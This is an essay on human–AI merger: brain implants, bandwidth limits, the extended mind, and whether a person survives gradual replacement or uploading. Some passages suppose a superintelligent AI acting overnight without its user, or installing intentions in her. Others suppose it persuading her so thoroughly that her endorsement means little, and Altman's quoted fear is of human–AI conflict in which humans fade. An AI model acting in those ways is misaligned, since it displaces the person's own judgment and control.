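# Merging humans with superintelligent AI: whether the person survives

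## What merging with an AI would involve, and the argument that it leaves a poorer copy

A merger of a human with AI is any process that makes a human mind and an AI system parts of one thinking system. It could happen through a brain implant, gradual replacement of the brain with artificial parts, or uploading, which means reproducing a person's mind on a computer. People in Silicon Valley call it "the merge". Most proposals concern superintelligent AI, which would far exceed the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Supporters hope that people who join such a system will share its abilities rather than fall behind it, and some also hope to live on after their bodies fail.

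Critics doubt that a person would survive merging with an AI. Some also doubt that the human would contribute anything, in which case the merged mind would be a poorer copy of the AI. Mergers could take very different forms, and these doubts apply more strongly to some than to others.

### Routes to a merger, from shallow to deep

The shallowest form of merging is a device that exchanges signals between a brain and an AI. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, put its first implant into Noland Arbaugh, a quadriplegic man, in January 2024. According to Ashlee Vance's *The Merge*, a story for LIFE magazine, a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. The implant picks up the electrical activity of nearby neurons and sends the signals wirelessly to a computer, so Arbaugh can move a cursor by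 intending to move it. Other companies want to avoid surgery. Naomi Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, predicts headbands that turn a wearer's half-formed thoughts into written instructions for AI agents, making the agents feel like a "natural, joyful extension of you".

Scott Alexander denies that a brain-computer interface would merge a person with an AI. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he compares the interface to a calculator inside the head, which is not much better than one in the hand.

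A deeper form of merging would have an AI layer take over more and more of a person's thinking. Elon Musk believes that everyone already has a crude version of this layer. In an August 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he divided the mind into the limbic system, which he treats as the seat of basic drives, the cortex, which thinks and plans, and a "tertiary" layer of phones and computers. For now, people consult these devices and then put them down. In *The Future of the Mind*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2019) imagines such technology moving into the brain. Someone gets a chip to improve working memory, another years later to connect to the internet, and then more chips. Schneider asks, "At what point will you even be you?"

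The futurist Ray Kurzweil describes a more ambitious version, in which microscopic robots link the outer brain to computers in the cloud and add virtual neurons to it, according to expanding.mind's outline of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, his book on merging with AI. The brain stays intact, but its share of the work shrinks. Kurzweil talks of a millionfold gain in intelligence. If intelligence could be added up, and the brain kept contributing what it does today, the biological part would supply about a millionth of the total.

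Gradual replacement swaps the brain for artificial parts, a little at a time, while the mind keeps running. Schneider arrives at this idea through a test for machine consciousness. If surgeons put chips into the areas of the brain that underlie conscious experience and nobody noticed any loss, that would be some reason to think the chips' material can support consciousness. The surgeons could in principle continue until the patient was, in her words, "a full-fledged AI". Parts that only did what the old neurons did would leave the patient no more intelligent, so to merge the patient with a superintelligent system, the new parts must also do more than the old ones or connect to something that does. Alexander thinks any real merger would end up close to gradual replacement, since it would mean rewiring every section of the brain until it is unclear in what sense the brain is still yours.

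The deepest route is uploading followed by enhancement. An upload can be the last stage of gradual replacement, or it can come from scanning a brain and running a copy of its organisation on a computer. Either way, it starts with roughly the abilities of the original. The merger itself happens when someone later adds memory or speed to the upload or joins it directly to an AI. Émile Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, expects uploads to share memories and personality traits so freely that the boundaries between individuals would blur into a hive mind, and proposes to class them as a new species, "digital posthumans". That is a guess about what uploads would choose to do, since running on a computer doesn't force a mind to share its memories.

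### Who proposes it, and why

Musk told Axios, in *Elon Musk*, that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he described the problem as one of bandwidth. He argued that a person's average output is below one bit per second, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody utters that many tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day. An AI might communicate at terabits per second. Even a benign AI, he suggests, would get bored, because talking to a human would be "like talking to a tree". Neuralink's long-term aim is therefore to let humans communicate with machines faster.

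The calculation treats each token as a single bit, which is too low, though a more accurate count would leave the gap almost as wide. The claim that more bandwidth would let people keep up with AI looks weaker. A faster channel helps only if the person has more to send, and Musk partly concedes this. He says that compressing thoughts into words may force people to work out what matters in them, and he expects people with more bandwidth to become "far more verbose".

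In October 2026 Musk offered a different view, according to *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader...* (IBTimes UK, 2026). He said that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still warned about the risks of AI. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. On this view, humanity could succeed without anyone merging with AI.

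Kurzweil is the most hopeful of the proposers. In September 2026 he still expected human and artificial intelligence to merge in less than two decades and make human intelligence a million times greater, according to the Hungarian site itmania.hu, in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. According to the outline of his book, he sees AI as an extension of ourselves, not a rival. He expects to survive the merger because he thinks of himself as a pattern. In a passage that Schneider quotes in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), he compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The molecules change every millisecond, but the pattern lasts for hours or years. Philosophers call this patternism, the view that a person is the computational pattern the brain carries out and survives wherever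 that pattern continues.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gives a strategic reason for merging. His 2017 essay, *The Merge*, assumes that superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first. It argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so the best hope is "one team" whose members care about each other's well-being. The alternative he sees is that humans act as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. Altman wanted to avoid that outcome in 2017, while Musk now describes it as a possible success.

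Altman also holds that the merge has already begun, since phones direct what people do and search engines determine what they think. This evidence fits poorly with his hope that humans and AI will form a team, because people who find it hard to resist being steered by algorithms, as he says he does, do not seem much like team members.

Altman's later remarks are milder. In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", a line TechRadar quoted in *We are past the event horizon*. That October, Brian Buntz (2025) reported in *Altman's rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams* that Altman was said to be staffing Merge Labs, a company that would use ultrasound to read brain activity. On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Torres sees this statement as an attempt to calm the public and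 contrasts it with Altman's 2016 remark to *The New Yorker* that he would love to have his brain uploaded. The two are easier to reconcile than Torres allows, since implants and AI layers both augment a person. Whether enough augmentation amounts to replacement is still an open question.

Some versions of merging are less dramatic. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay from about 2024, describes merging as a spectrum and expresses hope for earbuds, headsets and other devices that need no surgery. It says augmenting the brain is probably the only way for people to keep up with the changes AI will bring.

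Musk wants humans to keep pace with AI, Altman wants to prevent a conflict with it, and Kurzweil wants a larger mind that is still his own. A merger could achieve one of these goals and fail completely at another.

### Some terms

Most of the confusion in this subject comes from two meanings of "same". *Numerical identity* is being one and the same individual over time. *Qualitative identity* is being alike in character, memories and other properties. Identical twins may be very alike, but they are still two people. A woman of seventy has little in common with the girl of seven she once was, but on the ordinary view she is the same individual. Schneider illustrates the distinction with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which a company scans the brain of a dying man, Jake Sullivan, and builds an android with his memories and character. The man and the android both feel like Jake, but Schneider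 judges that they are "not the same person, any more than identical twins are". Philosophers disagree about what numerical identity consists in, and patternism is only one theory.

Here, a *person* is a being that can reason and is aware of itself as one individual with a past and a future. This definition allows for non-human persons and may exclude some human beings.

*Consciousness* is what Schneider calls "the felt quality of your mental life", such as the look of a sunset or the smell of coffee. *Affect* is narrower and covers only felt states that are good or bad for the one who has them, such as pleasure, fear and grief. Emotion in the everyday sense also includes things like a racing heart and the judgment that something is dangerous, but most of the argument depends on the feeling. It seems conceivable that a being could be conscious without affect, seeing the colours of the sunset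 but not caring about them. Affect, however, seems to require consciousness, since nobody can have a feeling that is not felt.

### The poorer-copy argument

No one seems to have published the whole case against merging on the ground that the human part is either redundant or useless. It turns up in pieces. Put together, the pieces give something like this:

1. A superintelligent AI already does everything a human intellect does, and does it better.
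2. What a human being has that such an AI may lack is emotion and a life history.
3. If the merger removes the emotion, what remains of the human duplicates, badly, what the AI already has.
4. If the merger keeps the emotion, the AI gains nothing it can use and has something extra to carry.
5. A merger either removes the emotion or keeps it.

Therefore the merged entity is either a diminished AI or a burdened one.

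Alexander comes closest to this in print. He predicts that a combined "Franken-entity" would soon do worse than AIs alone, citing chess as evidence. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but then the human stopped adding anything. He thinks that by the time a merger is technically possible, humans will also have stopped adding anything to AI thinking in general. This supports the conclusion about performance, but Alexander does not base it on emotion, so the dilemma in premises 3 to 5 needs other support.

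The first premise is nearly true by definition, because a superintelligent system is one that outdoes people at practically every intellectual task. Such a system could still have some use for help, though, so the premise supports less than it appears to. The second premise is easier to dispute. It says "may lack" because nobody knows whether an advanced AI would have feelings, and Schneider takes a wait-and-see position even on whether machines can be conscious. If the AI did have feelings, it might already have what human emotion would offer. The list in premise 2 may also be too short. *Humanity's Next Leap* suggests that an AI could use a close connection to a brain to get tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use constantly and have never written down.

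Premise 3 has a gap. The human brought emotion and a life history, and the premise removes only the emotion. Someone's memory of her grandmother's kitchen is not an inferior version of anything in the AI, because the AI has no such memory. To close the gap, a defender has to add that a life history without feeling is just information, which the AI could store as a file without merging with anybody. That may be true, but it is a substantial claim about what memories are and needs its own argument.

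Proponents of merging have the most to say about premise 4. When Fridman asked what use humans are to a superintelligent species, Musk answered that there is "some argument for humans as a source of will". He said that the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system but spends most of its effort trying to make the limbic system happy. A superintelligent layer on top might do the same. If he is right, emotion gives the whole system its goals and is not a burden. His remark is a sketch, and it assumes that the AI would otherwise have no goals of its own, or none that it preferred to human ones.

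Premise 5 is less a matter of pure logic than it appears, because emotion comes in degrees and kinds. A merger could dull grief but leave curiosity intact, or confine feeling to a small part of a vast system. A defender can reply that a partial loss makes the result partly diminished and partly burdened. That reply is fair, but it makes the dilemma look more like a trade-off.

Calling the merged entity "diminished" or "burdened" compares it with the AI alone, but it might still be an enormous improvement on the human who merged. Alexander more or less concedes this when he says that the rich eccentrics who try merging will end up "slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else". Someone who hoped only to be less far behind could see that as a reason to merge.

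### Four questions in one

Calling the merged being "only a poorer copy of the AI" combines at least four separate claims, and some could be true of it while others are false.

None of the five premises is about numerical identity, meaning whether the result is the same person. Being worse than an AI at mathematics doesn't affect whether someone is still Jake Sullivan.

Whether the merged being is a person is a separate question from whether it is the same individual as before. Schneider allows that the android in *Mindscan* may well be a person, although it is not Jake. It also seems possible for the same individual to survive without remaining a person. Many people would say this of a patient in an irreversible coma.

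Moral status, which means mattering in moral decisions for one's own sake, is distinct from both. Most people who think about a mouse in pain believe that it matters, but few believe that it is a person. Schneider also discusses the no-self view, which says that the self is an illusion, so there was never anyone to survive a merger. Someone who holds that view might still want to enhance, because they value higher forms of consciousness and would like their "successor" to have one.

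Usefulness to the AI, the last of the four, is the only one that premises 3 and 4 address directly. Arbaugh, describing his years in a wheelchair, told Vance, "I just draw in resources, and give nothing out." He was talking about the burden on his family, and no one would take the remark as evidence that he had stopped being Noland Arbaugh, or a person, or someone who mattered. The argument needs a further premise to get from "the AI has no use for the human part" to any of those conclusions. One candidate is that a system with no use for its human part would eventually discard it.

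## Connecting a brain to an AI: when the machine becomes part of the mind

Connecting a brain to a machine is the shallowest route to a merger and the only one that exists. So far it serves people who are paralysed or losing their speech. Whether such a connection could make an AI part of someone's mind depends partly on what passes through it. If a person sends commands and gets text back, she and the AI look like two thinkers in conversation.

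### What an implant reads and what it can write

The implants that restore communication mostly record from brain areas that send commands to muscles. Neuralink's device records commands for hand movements, and speech implants record commands for the mouth and throat. In July 2023, a surgeon at the University of California, Davis, put 256 electrodes into the brain area that coordinates speech in a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. "We're really detecting their attempt to move their muscles and talk," the neuroscientist Sergey Stavisky said in an article by Yehya for the university. The computer picks up commands that the muscles can no longer carry out, which is far from reading thoughts in general.

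*Brain implant restores gestures, speech for some paralysis patients through virtual avatars* (Stoddard, 2026) describes a device that may let paralysed people talk and gesture at the same time. Paradromics (2026), a company in Texas, announced in September that its first participant, a woman in her 60s with motor neuron disease, had spoken to her grandchildren on the phone in words she chose herself. The company also found that her brain activity showed distinct patterns for speech she attempted and speech she only imagined.

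Reading imagined speech would bring an AI closer to a person's thinking, but people rehearse many sentences that they decide not to say. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a better implant would also pick up words the user was only considering, actions she prepared and then cancelled, and moods she had not mentioned to anyone. Jiang argues that a decoded state counts as her communication only if she selects and confirms it.

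Much less data travels from the computer to the brain. Neuralink's current implant sends data only from the brain to the computer, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. The Paradromics participant receives her decoded words through her eyes and ears, as text and synthesised speech. Some implants do stimulate the brain, including those doctors use to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. Jiang cites an experiment in which artificial touch sensations improved a user's control of a robotic arm. In January 2026, IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability, Teases Blindsight Augment* reported that Neuralink also plans a device called Blindsight, which would bypass the eyes of blind people.

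A flash of light or a touch on the finger is still very different from an idea. Jiang doubts that anyone could upload even a physical skill. One pianist's brain activity would be of little use to another because it is specific to the first pianist's hands, muscles and years of corrected mistakes. Jiang leaves open whether facts and concepts would be easier. The AI still has to tell a person its conclusions, because no implant can yet put them directly into the person's thoughts.

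### How fast the connection runs

Neuralink measures speed with a game in which the user clicks the one highlighted square in a grid. A correct click earns more bits on a finer grid because it rules out more possibilities. Able-bodied people score 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and a participant called Nick passed 10 within his first week. On 1 October 2026 Neuralink reported a record of 11.32.

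On the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024, Musk said he expected speeds of 100 or 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a million in five years. Two years later, the record is only about a fifth higher than the 9.51 bits per second that Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, achieved.

Speech implants are slower by this measure but probably more useful. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Casey Harrell used his for two years without researchers present and produced two million words at 56 words per minute. These devices are still experimental. Neuralink has had more than 30 participants, and in November 2026 US regulators let it begin the kind of large trial that usually comes before an application for approval (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

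The hardware can carry far more data than its users send. ElonX estimates that the wireless link in Neuralink's implant can transmit roughly a megabit per second, about 100,000 times Arbaugh's score. In *Think Fast*, Paradromics claims over 200 bits per second for its own implant, but that is a benchmark of the device, not of how fast a patient communicates. So Musk's megabit already exists as raw signal, but most of it is noise or repeats the same small message about where the user wants the cursor to go.

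Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, describes its long-term mission as bridging "biological and artificial intelligence". In a blog post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), its staff say they want to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound and to "avoid implants into brain tissue". An unofficial tracker, BCI.INTEL's *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, lists the technology as pre-clinical, with no published human data.

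OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives AI a large role in the plan, where it would "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals". The software has to guess what the user means, and as it improves it will start finishing people's sentences. It may eventually be hard to tell whether the user wrote a sentence or merely accepted it.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that more electrodes will not make people communicate much faster, because people themselves are slow. They estimate that human thought and action run at about 10 bits per second. A bit here is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the rate measures how many possibilities a person can choose among in a given time. For an expert typist the sum is:

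2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

English carries only one bit per character because a reader can often guess the next letter. Tasks that depend less on the fingers give similar results. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder memorized the cube within about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second. The senses, by contrast, collect around a billion bits per second.

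| What the figure measures | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Information reaching the senses | about 1,000,000,000 | Zheng and Meister |
| Capacity of Neuralink's wireless link | about 1,000,000 | ElonX |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 | Zheng and Meister |
| Record for cursor control by implant | 11.32 | Neuralink |
| Expert typing | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Harrell's speech implant | about 4.7, by the typing formula | Constantin |

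Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that a faster connection would let people express a rich inner life. A person has only one thought at a time, but because her thought in the next second could be any of about a thousand, it feels as though she could have them all. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

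Zheng and Meister's own survey includes rates above 10 bits per second for reading. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure of 10 contested and estimates tens of bits per second for the slow stage of human thinking, which handles one thing at a time. This makes little difference to Musk's plan, because even 40 bits per second is negligible beside the terabits he expects from an AI.

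Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* disputes the estimate more directly. The company, which sells high-data-rate implants, calculates that controlling the body takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each, updated 10 times a second. But that figure is the most those joints could convey if each moved independently and every position were equally likely. In practice, someone reaching for a cup just decides to reach, and the shoulder, elbow and wrist follow in a well-practised pattern.

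Paradromics makes a stronger point when it says that completing a task is different from experiencing it. Hearing a description of the Grand Canyon takes few bits, but it is a poor substitute for seeing it. Zheng and Meister measure what people can pick out and act on, so their result doesn't show that experience contains equally little information (though they think people overestimate how much detail they see). This distinction matters more than typing speed to anyone who hopes a merger would enrich their experience.

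The estimate also doesn't measure how much information moves within the brain, which is far more than a person expresses. By Zheng and Meister's own figures, a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person expresses, and the optic nerve can carry up to 100 million. An AI that exchanged signals with millions of neurons, as a region of the brain does, might therefore avoid the limit on conversation. Nobody knows how to build such an AI, and building one would start to look like gradual replacement.

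No one knows whether thought itself could speed up. Zheng and Meister's data come from people using ordinary bodies. Jiang grants that these people's brains could be forming plans faster than their bodies carry them out, but doubts that planning is many times faster. Mammal brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand but have much the same rhythms, possibly because they all must control muscles that work at similar speeds.

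A person's contribution can still be important at a low rate. The answer to a marriage proposal is about one bit. A few words can change a great deal when the listener knows the context, and an AI that had lived with someone for years would know a lot of it. The 10-bit estimate makes it much less likely that people could keep up with an AI by talking to it faster, but it doesn't settle whether a slow person and a fast machine could form one mind.

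### Otto's notebook

On one influential view, a device needs very little bandwidth to become part of someone's mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that even a paper notebook can be part of one. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and goes. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They argue that a process that would count as thinking inside the head shouldn't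 be excluded just because it happens outside.

Clark and Chalmers thought that only some of the objects a person uses become part of her mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he relies on it constantly, can get at its contents easily and trusts them automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, which is why it is there. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this past acceptance was necessary, since people can acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

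In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that humans have always built "hybrid thinking systems" out of brains and tools, and that chatbots are another example. He cites the game of Go in response to the fear that AI will make people think less. After programs began beating the best players, humans started to make more original moves, and they were not just copying the machines. He also warns that generative AI is less dependable than a notebook, so people will have to learn when to trust it.

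A superintelligent AI connected to the brain would easily meet two of the conditions, constant use and easy access. Its user would probably also trust it automatically, perhaps more than she should. But it would do badly on past endorsement, because Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself, while the AI would supply conclusions that its user had never considered and often could not follow.

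One solution is to drop the requirement of past endorsement, as Clark and Chalmers tentatively suggest. But someone with a phone and a trusted encyclopaedia would then seem to believe everything in the encyclopaedia already. A superintelligent AI makes this problem much worse, because its user would count as believing answers to questions she couldn't understand.

The AI could also act without its user. Otto's notebook does nothing while he sleeps, but a superintelligent system could make plans, spend money and revise its views overnight. Clark and Chalmers allow that another thinker can hold some of a person's beliefs, such as a waiter who remembers what she likes to eat, but the waiter is still someone else. By the same reasoning, the AI's record of its user's memories and plans might be part of her mind, while the rest of the AI remained a separate agent.

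Under these conditions, the AI could also count as part of the user's mind without her counting as part of its mind, because she would rely on it constantly but it would rarely need to consult her. The kind of merger Musk and Altman mean seems to require each to be part of the other's mind.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two of the best-known critics of the extended mind, argue that a close causal connection to a thinking system doesn't make something part of that system. If they are right, even Otto's notebook is only a tool. An AI would be a different case because it would do some thinking of its own, and the question would be whose thinking that was.

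### Endorsement as a condition of survival

Otto would still be Otto if he lost the notebook he uses as his memory, so what counts as part of a person's mind doesn't settle whether she survives joining with an AI. Many philosophers think survival depends on *psychological continuity*, the overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character that link a person at one time to a person at another. *Psychological connectedness* refers to the direct links in these chains, and it comes in degrees. A woman of seventy may remember little of being seven, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered more of her childhood.

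In his talk *Surviving Cognitive Hybridization*, Facal asks what happens to these links when an AI takes over some of a person's remembering and deciding. He considers memory the easier part. If an AI reliably brings back a person's past experiences, he argues, it shouldn't matter that they are stored in silicon rather than neurons. Beliefs and intentions are more fragile. Suppose the AI works out overnight that its user should leave her job, and she wakes up already intending to resign. Her new intention comes from the AI's reasoning rather than her own earlier thinking.

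Facal's proposed solution is that a person must keep "a stable structure of belief, reason, and intention endorsement" that belongs to one unified agent. On this account, the woman survives the AI's help if she considers its reasons and endorses the decision as her own. If the system simply installs intentions in her, the connection to her earlier self weakens, even if she carries on smoothly.

Facal's condition captures something that the causal account misses, but it looks too strict as a test of whether someone is numerically the same person. Everyone picks up beliefs from parents, advertising and the people they grew up with without ever reflecting on them, and no one ceases to exist as a result. Facal can answer that his condition applies to the whole structure of someone's beliefs and intentions, so a few unexamined ones don't matter. But then endorsement becomes a matter of degree,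 and it is hard to say how much of it a person could lose before she ceased to exist. The condition seems more convincing as an account of when a belief or decision is really a person's own.

A superintelligent partner would make even that difficult to establish. Someone who reads 400 words a minute needs almost 42 hours to read a million words, and the AI could produce far more than that in a day. She could approve its conclusions in advance, as a patient leaves the details to a surgeon, but then she would be endorsing the AI, not the beliefs it gives her. The AI might also be so persuasive that she would accept nearly anything it told her, in which case even her sincere endorsement would be almost no evidence that the decision was hers.

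Facal's proposal is also in tension with the case of Otto. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of Otto's mind partly because he trusts it without stopping to think, while Facal wants the user to stop and think. The more seamlessly an AI fits into her mind, the fewer of its conclusions she will examine, so a connection that does well on one test will tend to do badly on the other.

### What people with implants say

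The closest thing to evidence about living with an advisory machine comes from a small epilepsy trial. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019), Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen people in the first human trial of an implant that predicted seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity without stimulating it, and a handheld unit showed a coloured light when a seizure was likely. The user could then take medication or get somewhere safe.

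Some of the six felt more confident and in control, while at least one found the constant warnings distressing. One woman grew so attached to the device that she said it "became me". When the company behind the trial ran out of money, she had to have it removed, and she told Gilbert, "I lost myself."

Her connection to the device carried very little information. A light with three colours conveys less than two bits at a time, and it reached her through her eyes. But the device was always there, and she trusted it with her safety, much as Otto trusts his notebook. Her report suggests that feeling joined to a machine depends more on reliance than on bandwidth. It also shows that removing a device can do serious harm, whether or not the device was literally part of the person. She was still there to describe the loss, so "I lost myself" must describe how she felt and who she took herself to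 be, not the end of her existence.

Deep brain stimulation goes further, because it changes what the brain does. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, most often to treat Parkinson's disease, and a generator sends steady pulses of current through them. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 Parkinson's patients for *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (2006). Their movement had improved, but about two-thirds said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after the operation. In a 2015 study led by Catharine Lewis, 6 of 27 patients noticed a change in their personality, while 10 of 23 caregivers noticed one in the patient. The caregivers may have seen changes the patients missed, or they may have been adjusting to a spouse who suddenly needed less care.

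Gilbert himself is sceptical of the larger claim that stimulation alters personality or identity. With John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen, he reviewed more than 1,500 articles for *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* and found very little first-hand research behind the many warnings that it does. Parkinson's disease can change personality too, and patients usually take less medication after surgery, so it is hard to isolate the effect of stimulation. The reviewers still considered the changes patients describe an important ethical concern. It is reasonable to conclude that some people do change, and that nobody knows how often stimulation is the cause.

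These studies are weak evidence about connecting a brain to a superintelligent AI. They had between six and a few dozen participants, and most of the patients were seriously ill, so relief from symptoms could explain much of what they felt. More importantly, none of the devices reasoned with its user or had plans of its own. A seizure warning was about as close as any of them came to giving its user a belief. Better evidence may come from people with speech implants, once the software starts finishing their sentences and they have to decide whether the words are theirs.

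## Replacing or copying the brain: whether the same person comes out

Everyone who has received a brain implant so far has kept their original brain. Gradual replacement and uploading would eliminate it, so the question of who, if anyone, exists afterwards becomes literal.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) describes how gradual replacement and scan-and-copy uploading might work. In the first, a tiny robot attaches to a neuron, learns to imitate its behaviour and connections, takes over its job and moves on to the next. In the second, technicians freeze the brain, analyse it layer by layer and load a record of its neurons into a computer model.

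Nobody can replace or copy a human brain, and it isn't clear what a scan would have to record. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* reports that 312 neuroscientists largely agreed that memories have a physical basis, but not on what it is. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) found that 17 of 21 people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival thought long-term memory lies mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) also raises the question of whether an upload would need a copy of the person's own body, or whether any working body would do.

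If all of this goes right and the result has the original's memories, habits and sense of humour, it is qualitatively identical to the person. Whether it is also numerically identical, that is, the same person, depends on what keeps a person in existence.

### Theories of what a person is

On psychological accounts, a person lasts as long as her psychological continuity does. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) explains the best-known version, Derek Parfit's. Parfit requires that the chains of mental links that make up this continuity be causal and not branch. They must be causal because a stranger who happened to have your exact memories would not be you. Patternism is the computational version of the psychological account, and the pattern includes perception, attention, memory and reasoning.

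On biological accounts, a person is either a brain or a living animal. If a woman's brain were gradually replaced with silicon, her heart would still beat and her cuts would still heal, so someone who thinks people are animals could perhaps say that she is still there. Coseru (2024), in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, prefers to see an organism as a process that builds and repairs itself, and that can continue even as all its matter changes. He finds it hard to imagine how a machine that depends on factories and power grids could do the same.

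Other philosophers think identity is a further fact, beyond everything there is to know about a body and a mind. Weir illustrates the appeal of this view with a "hemisphere upgrade", in which surgeons replace half your brain with silicon circuits. You know that someone with many of your traits will wake up, but you still want to know whether it will be you. It seems the answer must be yes or no, and some philosophers think it can be only if people have indivisible souls. But no one can track a soul. Weir adds that a superintelligent AI couldn't help, because it would lack data about souls, however much computing power it had.

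The bundle theory, one form of the no-self view, holds that a person is only a collection of linked states that belong to no underlying self. *Realism about the external world* (2026) considers a machine that recreates only some of a person's cells in a new body. Anyone who believes in a real self seems to need to say whether that person survived, while a bundle theorist can say that there is no fact of the matter. Coseru describes a Buddhist school, the Personalists, who thought the no-self view went too far. They argued that if there were no self at all, there could be no killing, because there would be no killer and no one to kill.

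The accounts give different verdicts on the two procedures, assuming for now that the result is conscious.

| Account | Gradual replacement | Scan-and-copy |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | The person survives | The person survives, if there is only one continuer |
| Patternism | The person survives | The person survives |
| Continuity of the brain | The person dies at some point along the way | The person dies |
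| Continuity of the living animal | The person may survive while the body lives | The person dies |
| Soul or further fact | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell, but there is no reason to expect a soul to move |
| No self | There was never anyone to survive | There was never anyone to survive |

### The man who walks out of the laboratory

Schneider uses the story of Jake Sullivan, the dying man in *Mindscan*, to argue against patternism. As she retells it in Nautilus, Jake lies in the scanner expecting to wake up in a healthy android body. Then the doctor tells him he can come out, and he finds he is still in the body with the tumour. The android gets his possessions, and Jake goes to a colony on the moon to live out the time he has left.

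Spelled out, the argument is this:

1. If patternism is true, anyone who has Jake's pattern is Jake.
2. When the scan ends, the man and the android both have Jake's pattern.
3. So the man is Jake, and the android is Jake.
4. If both of them are Jake, the man is the android.
5. The man is not the android, since one of them is on the moon and the other isn't.

The first premise must be false, so having the right pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake. It could still be necessary, and Schneider suggests adding a second requirement, an unbroken path through space and time. For example, a woman who goes out to get the mail passes through every point on her way from the door to the letterbox. The man on the moon has a path like that, which runs back through the laboratory to Jake's childhood. For the android to be Jake, Jake would have had to jump from his own body into the android's, so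 Schneider calls it an "unwitting impostor".

This repair gives up most of what patternists wanted. If survival requires an unbroken path, a scan can't save anyone, even when it destroys the original and the copy has no rival. People would have a reason to pay for a scan only if they wanted a replacement for themselves.

Schneider says the same of any kind of uploading, but the point is weaker against gradual replacement, where the new parts go into the same head. Coseru notes that the path is unbroken in that case, and that Schneider's remaining doubt is about what the new parts are made of. If a self depends on a working brain, replacing too much of the brain will at some point kill the patient. Schneider calls this danger "brain drain" in an interview with John Horgan, *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* She says that if she had a month to live, she might try some brain chips anyway and hope to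 be lucky.

### How patternists reply

The simplest reply is to rule out ties. On a closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. Jake is then the man on the moon, but if the scan had killed that man, Jake would have been the android. Weir shows that under rules like this, a copy you never meet could end your life, which is hard to believe. Suppose a company uploads your mind to one computer, and you survive. If it also uploads your mind to a second computer, neither upload has the better claim to be you, and they can't both be you, so you are dead.

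Another reply is branching identity, which Michael Cerullo developed and Wiley and Koene (2016) recommend in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*. On this view, a mind can split into several descendants with an equal claim to the past they share, so Jake was wrong to think that one of the two had to be the copy. Weir objects that if two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other, and much is true of the man that isn't true of the android. Defenders of branching must either give up that principle or treat a person as a type, something that can exist in many places at once.

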